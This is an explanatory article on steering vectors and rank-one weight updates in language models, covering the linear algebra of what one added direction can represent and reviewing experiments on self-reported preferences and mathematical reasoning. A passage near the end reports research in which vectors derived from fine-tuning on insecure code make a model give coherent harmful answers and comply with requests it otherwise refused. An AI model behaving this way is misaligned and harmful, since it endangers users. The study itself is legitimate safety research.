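# What a Single-Direction Weight Change Can and Cannot Make a Language Model Do

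## What is a single-direction weight change?

A single-direction weight change alters a language model by adding only multiples of one fixed vector at one place in the network. It is among the smallest deliberate edits people make to a model. In a model as wide as GPT-3 (12,288 coordinates), a square weight matrix holds about 151 million numbers, while a single-direction change to that matrix takes at most 24,576 numbers to specify. Researchers have still used changes of this size to shift a model's tone, its choices between gambles and the facts it recalls. It is harder to say which behaviours these changes cannot produce, and the answer depends on what the added vector does inside the network.

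### Where the vector goes

A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of every layer so far. Attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position on its own. Both kinds of layer take their input from the stream through one linear map and add their result back through another.

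A linear map multiplies an input vector x by a matrix W. Each coordinate of the output Wx is a weighted sum of the coordinates of x. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) lists six such matrices in each block of GPT-3: the query, key, value and output matrices in the attention layer, and an up-projection and a down-projection in the MLP. Some layers also add a bias, a vector that does not depend on x.

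The effect of an edit depends on which of these matrices it changes. The attention output matrix and the MLP down-projection feed the residual stream, so a vector added to their output enters the stream unchanged unless a normalisation step comes in between. A vector added to the output of the query matrix only changes which positions the attention layer draws from. Because x is the activation at a single token position, an edit can respond only to information already in that vector.

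The usual explanation for why adding a vector has an intelligible effect is that models represent features, which are properties of the input such as positive sentiment, as directions in activation space. If a feature has a direction u, then the dot product u·h measures how strongly the feature is present in an activation h, and adding a multiple of u to h strengthens it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence for this explanation for sentiment, grammatical gender, the Golden Gate Bridge and many other features. It also collects counterexamples, which show that not all features are directions. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for example, arrange the days of the week around a circle, so the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, and no single vector moves every day forward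 by one. Lee and colleagues point out that the weaker claim, that some features are directions, is hard to falsify and has to be checked for each feature and each model.

### The two forms

A single-direction change comes in one of two forms:

- constant shift: Wx becomes Wx + v
- rank-one update: Wx becomes Wx + b(a·x)

A constant shift adds the same vector v whatever the input. Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021), in *BitFit*, did this by training only the bias terms of the language model BERT, under 0.1% of its parameters, together with a small classifier on top. Other researchers leave the weights unchanged and add a steering vector to the activations while the model runs. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes the common method, which is to run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtract one set of activations from the other. Averaging over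 many such pairs gives a more robust vector. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, instead trained the vectors directly, with one at the end of every layer.

Both routes lead to the same operation. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write a steered layer as Wx plus its old bias plus mv, where m sets the strength, and note that this is simply a layer with a new bias. (Usage is loose, though. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) also counts as steering an added term that depends on the activation, and such a term is no longer a constant shift.)

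The rank-one update uses two vectors. The read vector a is a direction in the layer's input, and the write vector b is the direction added to the output. The dot product a·x, called the gate, is a single number that sets how much of b to add. The update replaces W with W + b aᵀ, where b aᵀ is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is bᵢaⱼ. For example, if b = (2, −1) and a = (1, 3), the outer product has rows (2, 6) and (−1, −3). Multiplying it by x = (1, 1) gives (8, −4), which is 4b, since a·x = 4. Every x gives a multiple of b. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs span, so b aᵀ has rank one.

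Most rank-one updates in the literature come from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer parameters, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. LoRA freezes the original matrix and learns an update BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows, for a small rank r that the user picks. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the update is initially zero. After training, the user can add BA to the frozen matrix so that the model runs as fast as it did before. When r = 1, B is the write vector and A is the read vector.

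Researchers can measure the gate. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) put a rank-one adapter on every attention and MLP matrix of a 32-billion-parameter model and recorded 448 gates at each token. One gate responded consistently to the word "Wait", and another to single-letter variables in mathematics. Although this set-up is called "rank one", it has 448 write vectors spread through the network. Sinii and colleagues likewise train one steering vector for each layer. Results from such set-ups may not hold for a single vector at one place.

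### How one form turns into the other

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) states that a constant shift cannot be written as a change to the weights, because the offset does not depend on the activations. This is true for the matrix alone, since any matrix sends x = 0 to 0, while a constant shift sends it to v. Standard LoRA has the same restriction because, as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes, updating only the weights leaves the bias unchanged. But if the layer has a bias, the shift can be added to it. Elhage and colleagues also mention a standard trick that removes the distinction between weights and bias by giving the input an extra coordinate that always equals 1, which makes the bias another column of the matrix. A read vector that picks out that coordinate has a gate of exactly 1 on every input, so a constant shift is a rank-one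 update with a constant gate.

Real inputs may not have a coordinate that is always 1, but a large component shared by all of them works nearly as well. For example, suppose a layer with three inputs and two outputs has a matrix W with rows (0.1, 1, 0) and (0.2, 0, 1), the write vector is still b = (2, −1), and every input vector has 10 as its first coordinate. The table compares two choices of read vector.

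| Input x | Gate, a = (0.1, 0.01, 0) | Vector added | Gate, a = (0.05, 0.5, −0.5) | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1, 0) | 1.01 | (2.02, −1.01) | 1 | (2, −1) |
| (10, 0, 1) | 1.00 | (2, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (10, −1, 0) | 0.99 | (1.98, −0.99) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (10, 0.8, 0) | 1.008 | (2.016, −1.008) | 0.9 | (1.8, −0.9) |

With a = (0.1, 0.01, 0), the gate stays within about one per cent of 1, so the update is effectively a constant shift by (2, −1). With a = (0.05, 0.5, −0.5), the same write vector changes the output for (10, 1, 0) from (2, 2) to (4, 1) but leaves the output for (10, 0, 1) at (1, 3). Rank-one factual editing, which changes what a model recalls about one subject, depends on finding a read vector like the second one.

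The input in the last row, (10, 0.8, 0), played no part in the choice of a, and it resembles (10, 1, 0), so it gets nine tenths of the edit. A leak is a non-zero gate on an input that the change was not meant to affect.

How far a rank-one update is from a constant shift depends on how much its gate varies across inputs. The best constant approximation to b(a·x), in the least-squares sense, is b times the average gate, and its mean squared error is the squared length of b times the variance of the gate. For the first three inputs, this error is about 0.0003 with the read vector (0.1, 0.01, 0) and 1.11 with (0.05, 0.5, −0.5). In the second case the approximation is useless because it adds a third of b to the intended input and to each of the other two. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) apply the same averaging to whole networks. They turn a LoRA adapter into a steering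 vector by averaging, over a set of activations, the rate at which a hidden layer changes as the adapter's strength increases from zero. They also prove a bound on the error, which grows with how much this rate varies between inputs.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 adapters on a single layer and compared the vectors that each adapter added at 40 token positions, half of them in an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value, so an adapter with room for 64 directions was using about one. But cosine similarity ignores length, and its absolute value also ignores sign, so this measurement doesn't show whether the gate was steady. Wang and colleagues tested that separately by extracting the direction and adding it unconditionally.

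Deleting a direction is also a rank-one update. To remove a direction r of length one from a layer's output, replace W with W − r rᵀW. The write vector is −r, the read vector is Wᵀr, and the gate is the amount of r in the original output. In the example layer, with r = (0.6, 0.8), the input (10, 1, 0) has output (2, 2) and a gate of 2.8. Subtracting 2.8r leaves (0.32, −0.24), which is perpendicular to r. If the original output contains no r, the update does not change it. The same is true when the sign is flipped to amplify r, and *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* concludes that amplification cannot create a feature that was absent, whereas a constant shift can.

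### Three meanings of "cannot"

The sentence "a single-direction change cannot do this" has three meanings, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

Saying that a single-direction change "cannot" produce a behaviour may be a mathematical claim that no setting of the vectors produces it. Some cases are easy to prove at the layer itself. For example, a constant shift cannot add v to one input and nothing to another. Such proofs are much harder for a whole network, because the later layers are not linear and may respond to the same added vector differently in different contexts. Theory has more to offer on what weight changes can do. *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2023) proves, for randomly drawn transformers, that adapters of rank at least half the model's width, together with retuned biases, can make one model match another exactly. The theorem shows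 that this rank is sufficient, but it does not rule out a smaller one for a particular behaviour.

It may also mean that a suitable setting exists but training does not find it. For example, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the inputs and outputs of a function hidden behind a codename, then asked it to describe the function. The model barely succeeded with adapters on all layers, but did well with an adapter on a single early or middle layer. Training on all layers could have reached the same solution by leaving the other adapters at zero, but it did not. Wang and colleagues suspect overfitting.

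Training may also find a setting that works but disturbs other inputs or lowers the quality of the output. The leak in the table is a small example. Xu and colleagues measured a larger one in two models, of 7 and 9 billion parameters. They tracked how strongly each model favoured a target concept and, separately, how likely it was to complete the task coherently. As they increased the strength of the change, the preference rose roughly in a straight line and then levelled off. Coherence was highest near zero strength and fell on both sides. LoRA and ordinary weight updates produced similar curves, so the loss of coherence is not specific to single-direction changes.

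A failed training run doesn't show whether suitable parameter values don't exist or training just didn't find them. When Sinii and colleagues trained steering vectors on grade-school mathematics problems, a small Qwen model specialised in mathematics reached 79.9% accuracy, compared with 86.5% with full fine-tuning and 85.4% with rank-four LoRA. They suspect that adding the same vector at every token position limits performance, in which case the gap would reflect what the vectors can represent. They also acknowledge that they tried only a narrow range of training settings, so better tuning might close some of the gap. A successful run is more informative because it shows that suitable parameter values exist.

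A single-direction weight change may be unable to produce three kinds of behaviour. The first is conditional behaviour, which has to appear on some inputs and not others, while a constant shift adds the same vector on every input. The second is rewiring, which requires changing how several features affect the output, each in its own way, with only one write vector. The third is new factual associations, because the model may have no existing feature to strengthen for a fact it never learned.

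## How much can a single direction do?

Researchers have used one added vector to get a model to describe a function it was shown only through examples and to report its own risk preference. They have also brought small models close to the mathematics scores of full fine-tuning by adding one vector per layer. Anyone who claims that single-direction changes cannot produce some behaviour has to explain how that behaviour differs from these.

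### Replacing an adapter with one vector

Wang and colleagues studied out-of-context reasoning, in which a fine-tuned model answers questions using information that its training examples only imply. They trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on three tasks. In the risky-choice task, the model learned to pick the riskier of two options (or, in another version, the safer one) without seeing either option labeled as risky or safe. The researchers then asked it about its attitude to risk. In the function task, the model saw only examples of a function, such as f(x) = 3x + 2, under a random six-letter codename, and then had to describe the function. In the city task, it learned distances and compass directions between "City 12345" and other cities, and then had to name the real city and answer questions about it.

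A rank-64 adapter on the MLP down-projection of a single layer worked best at layer 22 for risky choices, layer 2 for 3x + 2 and layer 15 for Tokyo. Since the vectors that each adapter added lay almost along one line, Wang and colleagues tried to replace the whole adapter with one vector. They took the vectors d₁, …, d₂₀ that the adapter added at the last 20 tokens of a passage and found a direction u of length one in either of two ways:

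- They took the first principal component, which is the direction along which the vectors vary most.
- They rescaled each vector to length one and averaged the results.

They set the strength by averaging dᵢ·u over the 20 tokens and multiplying u by that average. Averaging discards the gate. If an adapter added 3u at half of the tokens and u at the other half, the replacement would add 2u everywhere. If the adapter added 2u at half and −2u at the rest, the replacement would add nothing.

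On the function task, the extracted vectors came close to the adapter when added in early layers, but their results varied more and generalised less well. Averaging therefore lost some of what the adapter did. Vectors that Wang and colleagues trained directly, starting from a random vector of length one, matched or beat the adapters on all three tasks, although on the city task with Tokyo both methods had appreciable success only around layers 14 to 16.

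Wang and colleagues, however, added the directly trained vectors only at selected tokens. In the risky-choice task, they added the vector at the last token before the model's answer. In the function and city tasks, they added it at the tokens of the codename. They therefore set the gate themselves, to 1 on the codename and 0 everywhere else, and the vector only had to supply the content, for example that this name stands for 3x + 2. A bias can't be restricted to the codename, and a rank-one update would need a read vector that picks it out. The experiments show that one write vector can encode the identity of a function or a city, but they don't show whether a weight change could attach that identity to one name only. Wang and colleagues did add the extracted vectors unconditionally, but their test questions were about the function with the codename, so they would not have noticed an effect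 on other names.

More than one vector can also work for the same task. When Wang and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, they got vectors that still worked despite having low cosine similarity to one another. Some vectors could be interpreted by multiplying them by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into scores for each token. The vector extracted from an adapter trained on safe choices favoured "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, as well as the unrelated word "clarinet", while the Tokyo vector favoured nothing recognisable.

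### A rank-one adapter in one layer

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reduced the adapter itself to rank one. They fine-tuned one model to make risky economic choices, another to write insecure code and a third to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get its partner to say a target word, here "ring" or "spring", without saying it first or giving away its aim. The researchers then asked the models about themselves, with questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?", and measured the share of answers that reflected the trained behaviour.

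| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Make Me Say, "ring" | Make Me Say, "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-one adapter, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Extracted vector | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Directly trained vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Replacing a rank-one adapter with a constant vector mainly tests whether the gate has to vary. For these questions it hardly has to, since the extracted vector lost nine points on insecure code and at most three elsewhere, and the directly trained vector lost none.

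On Make Me Say, the rank-one adapter still scores lower than the large one, by 6 points for "ring" and 12 for "spring". The directly trained vector narrows the gap for "spring" to 7 points. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that the game is more complex than the other two tasks, in both behaviour and language. But the two adapters differ in rank and in the number of layers and matrices they change, so the comparison can't show which difference accounts for the gap. The researchers also set LoRA's scaling factor to 256 for the rank-one adapter and 32 for the large one, because earlier work had found that rank-one adapters match larger ones only when the factor is large. The rank-one adapter's scores also come from its best layer, which may overstate its performance.

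The scores measure what a model reports about itself, not how well a rank-one adapter plays Make Me Say, which takes several turns of conversation and depends on the partner's replies. A vector that makes "risk" a more likely answer to every question about preferences would score perfectly on the risky-choice test. The table has no row for an untrained model, but when Bozoukov and colleagues applied vectors from the risky-choice task to the insecure-code test, and vice versa, the scores were between 0.10 and 0.22, so not just any vector produces a high score. The two tasks also needed separate vectors, since the cosine similarities between the two sets of vectors ranged from −0.27 to 0.19.

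### Mathematical reasoning

Solving a word problem takes a chain of different steps, so a constant shift seems less likely to help a model do that than to make it state a preference. Sinii and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train their layer-by-layer steering vectors on math problems. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and only solutions with the correct answer in the required format earned a reward. They used four models and two datasets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and the harder MATH. The table gives four of their sixteen comparisons, as percentages of correct answers.

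| Model | Trained on / tested on | Untrained | Steering vectors | Rank-four LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K / GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH / MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K / GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH / GSM8K | 1.1 | 45.2 | 52.5 | 52.1 |

The steering vectors matched or beat full fine-tuning in six of the sixteen comparisons and fell 1 to 7 points short in the other ten. In the eight cases where they fell more than four points short, LoRA always did better than the vectors but caught up with full fine-tuning in only one. These results only partly support Sinii and colleagues' claim that LoRA always closes the remaining gap, which they take as a sign that the task needs a more targeted change than a constant vector.

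Llama-3.1-8B made one of the largest gains, from 1.1% to 70.4%, but it is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from a few added vectors. A model that ignores the required answer format scores close to zero however well it calculates, so part of the gain probably comes from learning the format.

Sinii and colleagues interpret their results using the working assumption that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already has. If so, a model that improves with steering vectors must already have had the skill. The argument depends entirely on this assumption, which is not obviously true, since a constant shift can also introduce a feature that was absent. The conclusion needs evidence that doesn't depend on the assumption.

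Some of that evidence comes from Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), who trained a vector at one layer at a time in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. On average over six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 14.3 before training, 43.8 after full fine-tuning and 42.9 with a vector in every layer. The best single layer reached 40.1, or 87% of the gain from full fine-tuning. For these scores, the model sampled each token according to its probabilities. When the untrained model instead took the most probable token every time, it scored 24.8, which is about a third of the gain without any training. Several single-layer vectors also matched the full set of vectors when the model chose tokens this way. The researchers suggest that a single vector learns the right mechanism but can't, on its own, concentrate enough probability on the model's preferred tokens.

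A vector in the last layer closed about half of the gap to full fine-tuning. No later layer processes this vector, so it can only make some tokens more likely and others less likely. Although the same vector was present at every position, its main effect was to raise the probability of "To" as the first word of the solution. When the researchers appended "To" to each prompt and left the model unchanged, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain, so the model must already have been able to solve those extra problems. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the corresponding word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

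### Reasoning with a handful of parameters

Later work trained far fewer parameters. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training just 13 parameters with reinforcement learning. Supervised training of the same 13 parameters on worked solutions raised it to only 83%.

A change with 13 parameters is not a single-direction change. The method, TinyLoRA, starts from the singular value decomposition of each frozen matrix, which writes the matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size. It keeps the two largest pieces, as matrices U, Σ and V, and replaces W with

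W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vₖPₖ)Vᵀ

where the matrices Pᵢ are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, …, vₖ, and many matrices share the same ones. Each matrix still gets its own change of rank up to two, along directions taken from its own weights, so 13 numbers control write vectors throughout the network. The result shows how little information the training has to supply, and much less about what one write vector can do.

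Morris and colleagues hypothesize that the difference between the two kinds of training comes from how much information the model has to fit. In supervised training, it has to fit every token of a worked solution, including wording that has nothing to do with getting the answer right. In reinforcement learning, the useful signal for each problem is a handful of rewards. Four attempts, each marked right or wrong, give at most four bits. They also suggest that 13 numbers can be enough because the knowledge is already in the model and only the style has to change, for instance towards longer answers.

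The size of the gain depends on the starting score. Another comparison in the same paper takes its baseline from earlier work. There, the untrained model already scores 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 parameters on MATH raises this to 91.8%. The average across six benchmarks rises from 40.3 to 50.1, while full fine-tuning raises it to 55.2.

Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, also build on the finding that the rank-one components of the weight change account for most of the reasoning gained through reinforcement learning. They add that these components preserve mathematical reasoning but not the model's other knowledge.

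*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025), however, compares more than twelve kinds of adapter and concludes that there is an "expressivity floor", below which very small adapters, including rank-one ones, severely limit what a model can learn about reasoning. This result may be due to the training settings rather than to a limit on what these adapters can represent. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates at each update size because the best rate changes with the size. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, found that a LoRA adapter of rank 64 reached 73.1% accuracy on a set of hard mathematics problems, while one of rank 128 reached only 4.7%. A rank-128 adapter can represent every update that a rank-64 adapter can, so its low accuracy must have come from training.

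### Adapters that do not reduce to one vector

The 448 rank-one adapters that Ward and colleagues trained recovered between 73% and 90% of the benchmark gains from full fine-tuning. On the MATH500 benchmark, for example, accuracy rose from 83.4% to 91.0%, against 92.2% with full fine-tuning. But their tests of the learned directions as steering vectors were inconclusive. They had to add more than 50 times the usual amount to see any effect, and at that strength the model tended to backtrack and write "Wait". The adapters may depend on gates that open at particular tokens, which a constant vector can't imitate, or the 448 directions may only work together, but Ward and colleagues draw no conclusion.

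Wang and colleagues and Bozoukov and colleagues chose their behaviours in advance. Reducing a behaviour to one vector looks less reliable when nobody has chosen it beforehand. In one unsupervised search, an experimenter fine-tuned Qwen1.5-14B twenty times, with rank-two adapters in all 48 blocks and an objective that favoured fluent text unlike the original model's. The experimenter then averaged the change in activations to get a vector for each block, and had another language model describe how the adapters and the vectors had each changed the model's answers. The descriptions agreed closely in five of the twenty runs, including ones that produced follow-up questions, a preachy tone and an empathetic tone. In another run, the adapters made the model rude in almost every answer, but the vectors did not.

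This is weak evidence about how often reduction fails. The similarity scores all lay between about 0.71 and 0.86, and no obvious threshold separated successes from failures. Adapters in 48 blocks can also differ from a constant shift in many more ways than an adapter in one layer can.

A closer test used emergent misalignment, the tendency of models trained on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Adapters in a single layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct produced it at three of the four layers tested. The experimenters compared the vectors that each adapter added at different tokens, averaged the most consistent ones and added the result to the original model. They had to multiply this average by 20 to 150, depending on the layer, to get harmful answers. When the vector was strong enough to match the adapter's level of misalignment, the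 steered model was less coherent than the model with the adapter. The experimenters tried only four of the model's 64 layers, so a vector from another layer may work better.

More recent results are stronger. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations over 6,000 prompts. When they added the resulting vectors to the original model at three times their normal strength, the steered model gave coherent harmful answers to a larger share of requests than the fine-tuned model did. Its answers also contained less stray code, and it complied with some requests that the fine-tuned model refused. Steering therefore strengthened the general harmfulness but lost some of the narrow habit that the training data had taught. These results don't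 contradict the earlier experiment, because Cao and colleagues used a newer model and a different test, and they added the vectors throughout the prompt but only to the first tokens of each answer.

### What the base model already had

Wang and colleagues propose an explanation for their successes: the original model already represents the concept, other parts of the network already use that representation, and training finds a vector that activates it. One of their checks supports this directly. They took the model's average activations for a real name such as "London", subtracted its activations for the codename, and added the difference at the codename. In early layers this worked well, although nobody had trained the vector. All the knowledge about London was in place, and the vector only had to connect a new name to it. (The trained vectors pointed in quite different directions from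 this one, so the explanation does not say which vector training will find.)

The differences between models fit the same explanation. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same score, and they suggest that Qwen's original training may have included similar problems. Larger models also needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones. Vectors trained on one model can also work in a related one. Sinii and colleagues moved vectors trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B into its instruction-tuned version and got 94% of the improvement that vectors trained on that version gave. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the instruction-tuned 7B model worse.

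The reasoning experiments with steering vectors use a training method that works only if the model can already do some of the task. The method weights each solution by its reward minus the average reward for that problem. If every attempt at a problem is wrong, all these differences are zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Training can therefore only reinforce the kinds of solution that the model already produces some of the time. The same holds in a looser sense for the other tasks, since a language model can pick a risky option or write insecure code before fine-tuning. None of these successes required a single vector to supply a skill or fact that the model lacked.

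## What does linear algebra rule out?

Linear algebra determines exactly what a single-direction change to a single linear layer can do. Suppose the layer turns an input x into Wx, and we want to change its outputs on the inputs k₁, …, kₙ from Wkᵢ to Wkᵢ + rᵢ. If the inputs are linearly independent, a rank-one update to W can make all these corrections if and only if the vectors r₁, …, rₙ are parallel. Adding the same vector to every output can make them only if they are all equal. Whole networks are much less restricted, because nonlinear steps and other layers can turn one added direction into many.

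### The rank condition

Let Δ be the update to W. It has to satisfy Δkᵢ = rᵢ for every i, which in matrix form is ΔK = R, where the columns of K are the inputs and the columns of R are the corrections. Assume for now that the inputs are linearly independent, so that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Then the smallest possible rank of Δ equals the rank of R, for two reasons:

- A smaller rank is impossible. Every correction is an output of Δ, so the outputs of Δ span at least as many directions as the corrections do.
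- The rank of R is enough. Because the inputs are independent, the matrix K⁺ = (KᵀK)⁻¹Kᵀ exists, and K⁺K is the identity. The update Δ = RK⁺ therefore satisfies ΔK = R, and multiplying R by another matrix cannot raise its rank.

A rank-one update b aᵀ can only make corrections of the form rᵢ = cᵢb. For linearly independent inputs kᵢ, the numbers cᵢ can be anything, including zero, because some read vector a satisfies a·kᵢ = cᵢ for every i.

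If the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) need corrections of (2, 0) and (4, 0), a rank-one update can make both because the corrections are parallel, for example with b = (2, 0) and a = (1, 2). The best constant shift is the average correction, (3, 0), which misses each target by 1 and leaves a total squared error of 2. *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* gives a similar example in a toy classification task, where moving every activation by one fixed vector was not enough and moving each by a vector that depended linearly on the activation worked better.

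If the corrections are instead (2, 0) and (0, 2), they span two directions, so no rank-one update can make both. If the write vector points along (cos θ, sin θ), the best update adds, for each input, the part of the correction that lies along that direction. The squared errors are then 4 sin²θ and 4 cos²θ, which sum to 4 for every θ, compared with 8 without an update.

| Write direction | Added at (1, 0) | Added at (0, 1) | Squared errors | Total |
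|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 and 4 | 4 |
| (0.87, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.87) | (0.87, 0.5) | 1 and 3 | 4 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | 4 and 0 | 4 |

The best single direction can fix one input and leave the other alone, half-fix both, or do anything in between. Half-fixing both adds the same vector to each, so a constant shift does equally well without a gate. Likewise, for n perpendicular corrections of equal length, the best single direction removes 1/n of the squared error with or without a gate, which is 1% when n is 100.

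When the corrections differ in length, the gate again gives the rank-one update a lower error than a constant shift. For (2, 0) and (0, 1), the best rank-one update makes the first correction exactly and ignores the second, which leaves a squared error of 1. The best constant shift, (1, 0.5), leaves 2.5. In general, the best rank-one approximation of R keeps only the largest piece of its singular value decomposition (the Eckart–Young theorem). The squared error is the sum of the squares of the remaining singular values, which are the sizes of the other pieces.

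Nearly parallel inputs can still be linearly independent, so an exact solution exists, but it can have large effects on other inputs. For the gate to be 1 on (1, 0) and 0 on (1, 0.1), the read vector has to be (1, −10). The gate is then 2 on (1, −0.1), a similar input that wasn't used to choose the read vector, so that input gets twice the change intended for (1, 0).

The rank condition also requires every coordinate of each correction to be specified, but a desired behaviour seldom specifies them all. Suppose only the first output coordinate matters at (1, 0) and only the second matters at (0, 1). The corrections are then (2, ?) and (?, 2). Filling both blanks with 2 makes them equal, so the constant shift (2, 2) meets both requirements. The earlier version needed two directions only because it also required the other coordinate to stay unchanged.

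In signal processing, the general form of this problem is called matrix sensing, which means recovering a low-rank matrix from measurements that are weighted sums of its entries. Li and colleagues show that LoRA on a single linear layer is exactly this problem. Dropping a measurement can lower the rank that a solution needs but can never raise it. A proof that some behaviour requires two directions must therefore show that no set of parallel corrections would produce it. Finding one rank-two set that produces the behaviour is not enough.

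### More inputs than dimensions

A layer with d input coordinates can have at most d linearly independent inputs, and a language model processes far more token activations than that. Suppose the example also includes the input (1, 1). Since (1, 1) is the sum of the other two inputs, every matrix update gives it the sum of their corrections. If those corrections are (2, 0) and (4, 0), it gets (6, 0), and no update of any rank can give it a different correction while keeping the other two.

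If the inputs are linearly dependent, an exact update exists only if every linear relation among them also holds among the corrections. When this condition is met, the smallest possible rank is still the rank of R, and the same formula gives the update, with K⁺ generalised to the pseudoinverse.

A constant shift can add (2, 0) at all three inputs, but a rank-one update cannot, because gates of 1 on (1, 0) and (0, 1) force a gate of 2 on (1, 1). In a layer without a bias, some changes are therefore possible only as constant shifts and others only as rank-one updates. If every input is given an extra coordinate equal to 1, the three inputs become (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). These are linearly independent, so the gate can take any three values, including 1 on all three inputs.

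Even with the extra coordinate, the gate can't be 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), because its values at each pair of opposite corners must have the same sum. An earlier nonlinear step can remove this limit. For example, if the model has already computed max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other corners, a read vector can select that number. The inputs to an MLP down-projection have passed through a nonlinear step, so this matrix is a better place for a selective change than the example's plain sum would suggest.

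A single-direction change usually can't fit thousands of inputs exactly, so the useful measure is the average error, which depends on which directions the inputs lie along. Conangla Planes (2026), in *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?*, describes an update with two singular directions, the larger of which is perpendicular to every input in the task. A rank-one approximation chosen by size alone would keep that larger direction and discard the only one that affects the task. Weighting the update by the task's inputs before computing its singular values avoids this problem.

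An adapter whose stable rank is close to 1 may still depend on more than one direction. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them, so an update with singular values 10 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.01. Li and colleagues describe LLaMA2-7B adapters with an allowed rank of 32 and a stable rank close to 1, and they take the low values as a sign that LoRA often uses only one direction. But stable rank is calculated from the weights alone. If the task's inputs rarely activate the large direction, the small one may matter more. Finding out would require removing the small direction and testing the model.

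### Networks built only from low-rank matrices

Some theorems about low rank seem to rule out far more than the rank condition does. *Structural Correspondence and Universal Approximation in Diagonal Plus Low-Rank Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer whose two weight matrices both have low rank. The first matrix maps the input to the hidden layer, a nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit, and the second matrix produces the output.

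If each output is a single number, even rank one is enough to fit any finite dataset. Chen and colleagues prove that a rank-one hidden layer with M units can produce any M chosen numbers at M distinct inputs. The hidden layer reduces each input x to one number, v·x. As long as v gives every training input a different number, the rest is a matter of fitting a curve in one variable. Fitting a finite list is much easier than approximating a function everywhere, however, and Chen and colleagues identify two obstacles:

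- Affine collapse concerns the output. If the second matrix has rank r, every output is a fixed bias plus a vector from an r-dimensional space. With r = 1, all outputs lie on one line, so the network cannot produce the three outputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).
- Orthogonal blindness concerns the input. If the first matrix has rank one, two inputs with the same v·x always produce the same output. With v = (1, 0), the network cannot distinguish (1, 0) from (1, 5).

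Neither obstacle applies directly to a fine-tuned model, because the rank-one matrix is added to the original matrix W. The addition changes W's rank by at most one. If W is a full-rank square matrix of width 12,288, the sum maps at most one input direction to zero, and its outputs span at least 12,287 dimensions. A rank-one matrix alone would map 12,287 independent input directions to zero.

Both restrictions do apply to what the update adds at that layer. The added vectors all lie on the line through b, and inputs with the same gate get the same addition. For example, with a = (1, 2), the inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 1) both have a gate of 1, so the update adds b to each. Their total outputs can still differ because Wx can differ.

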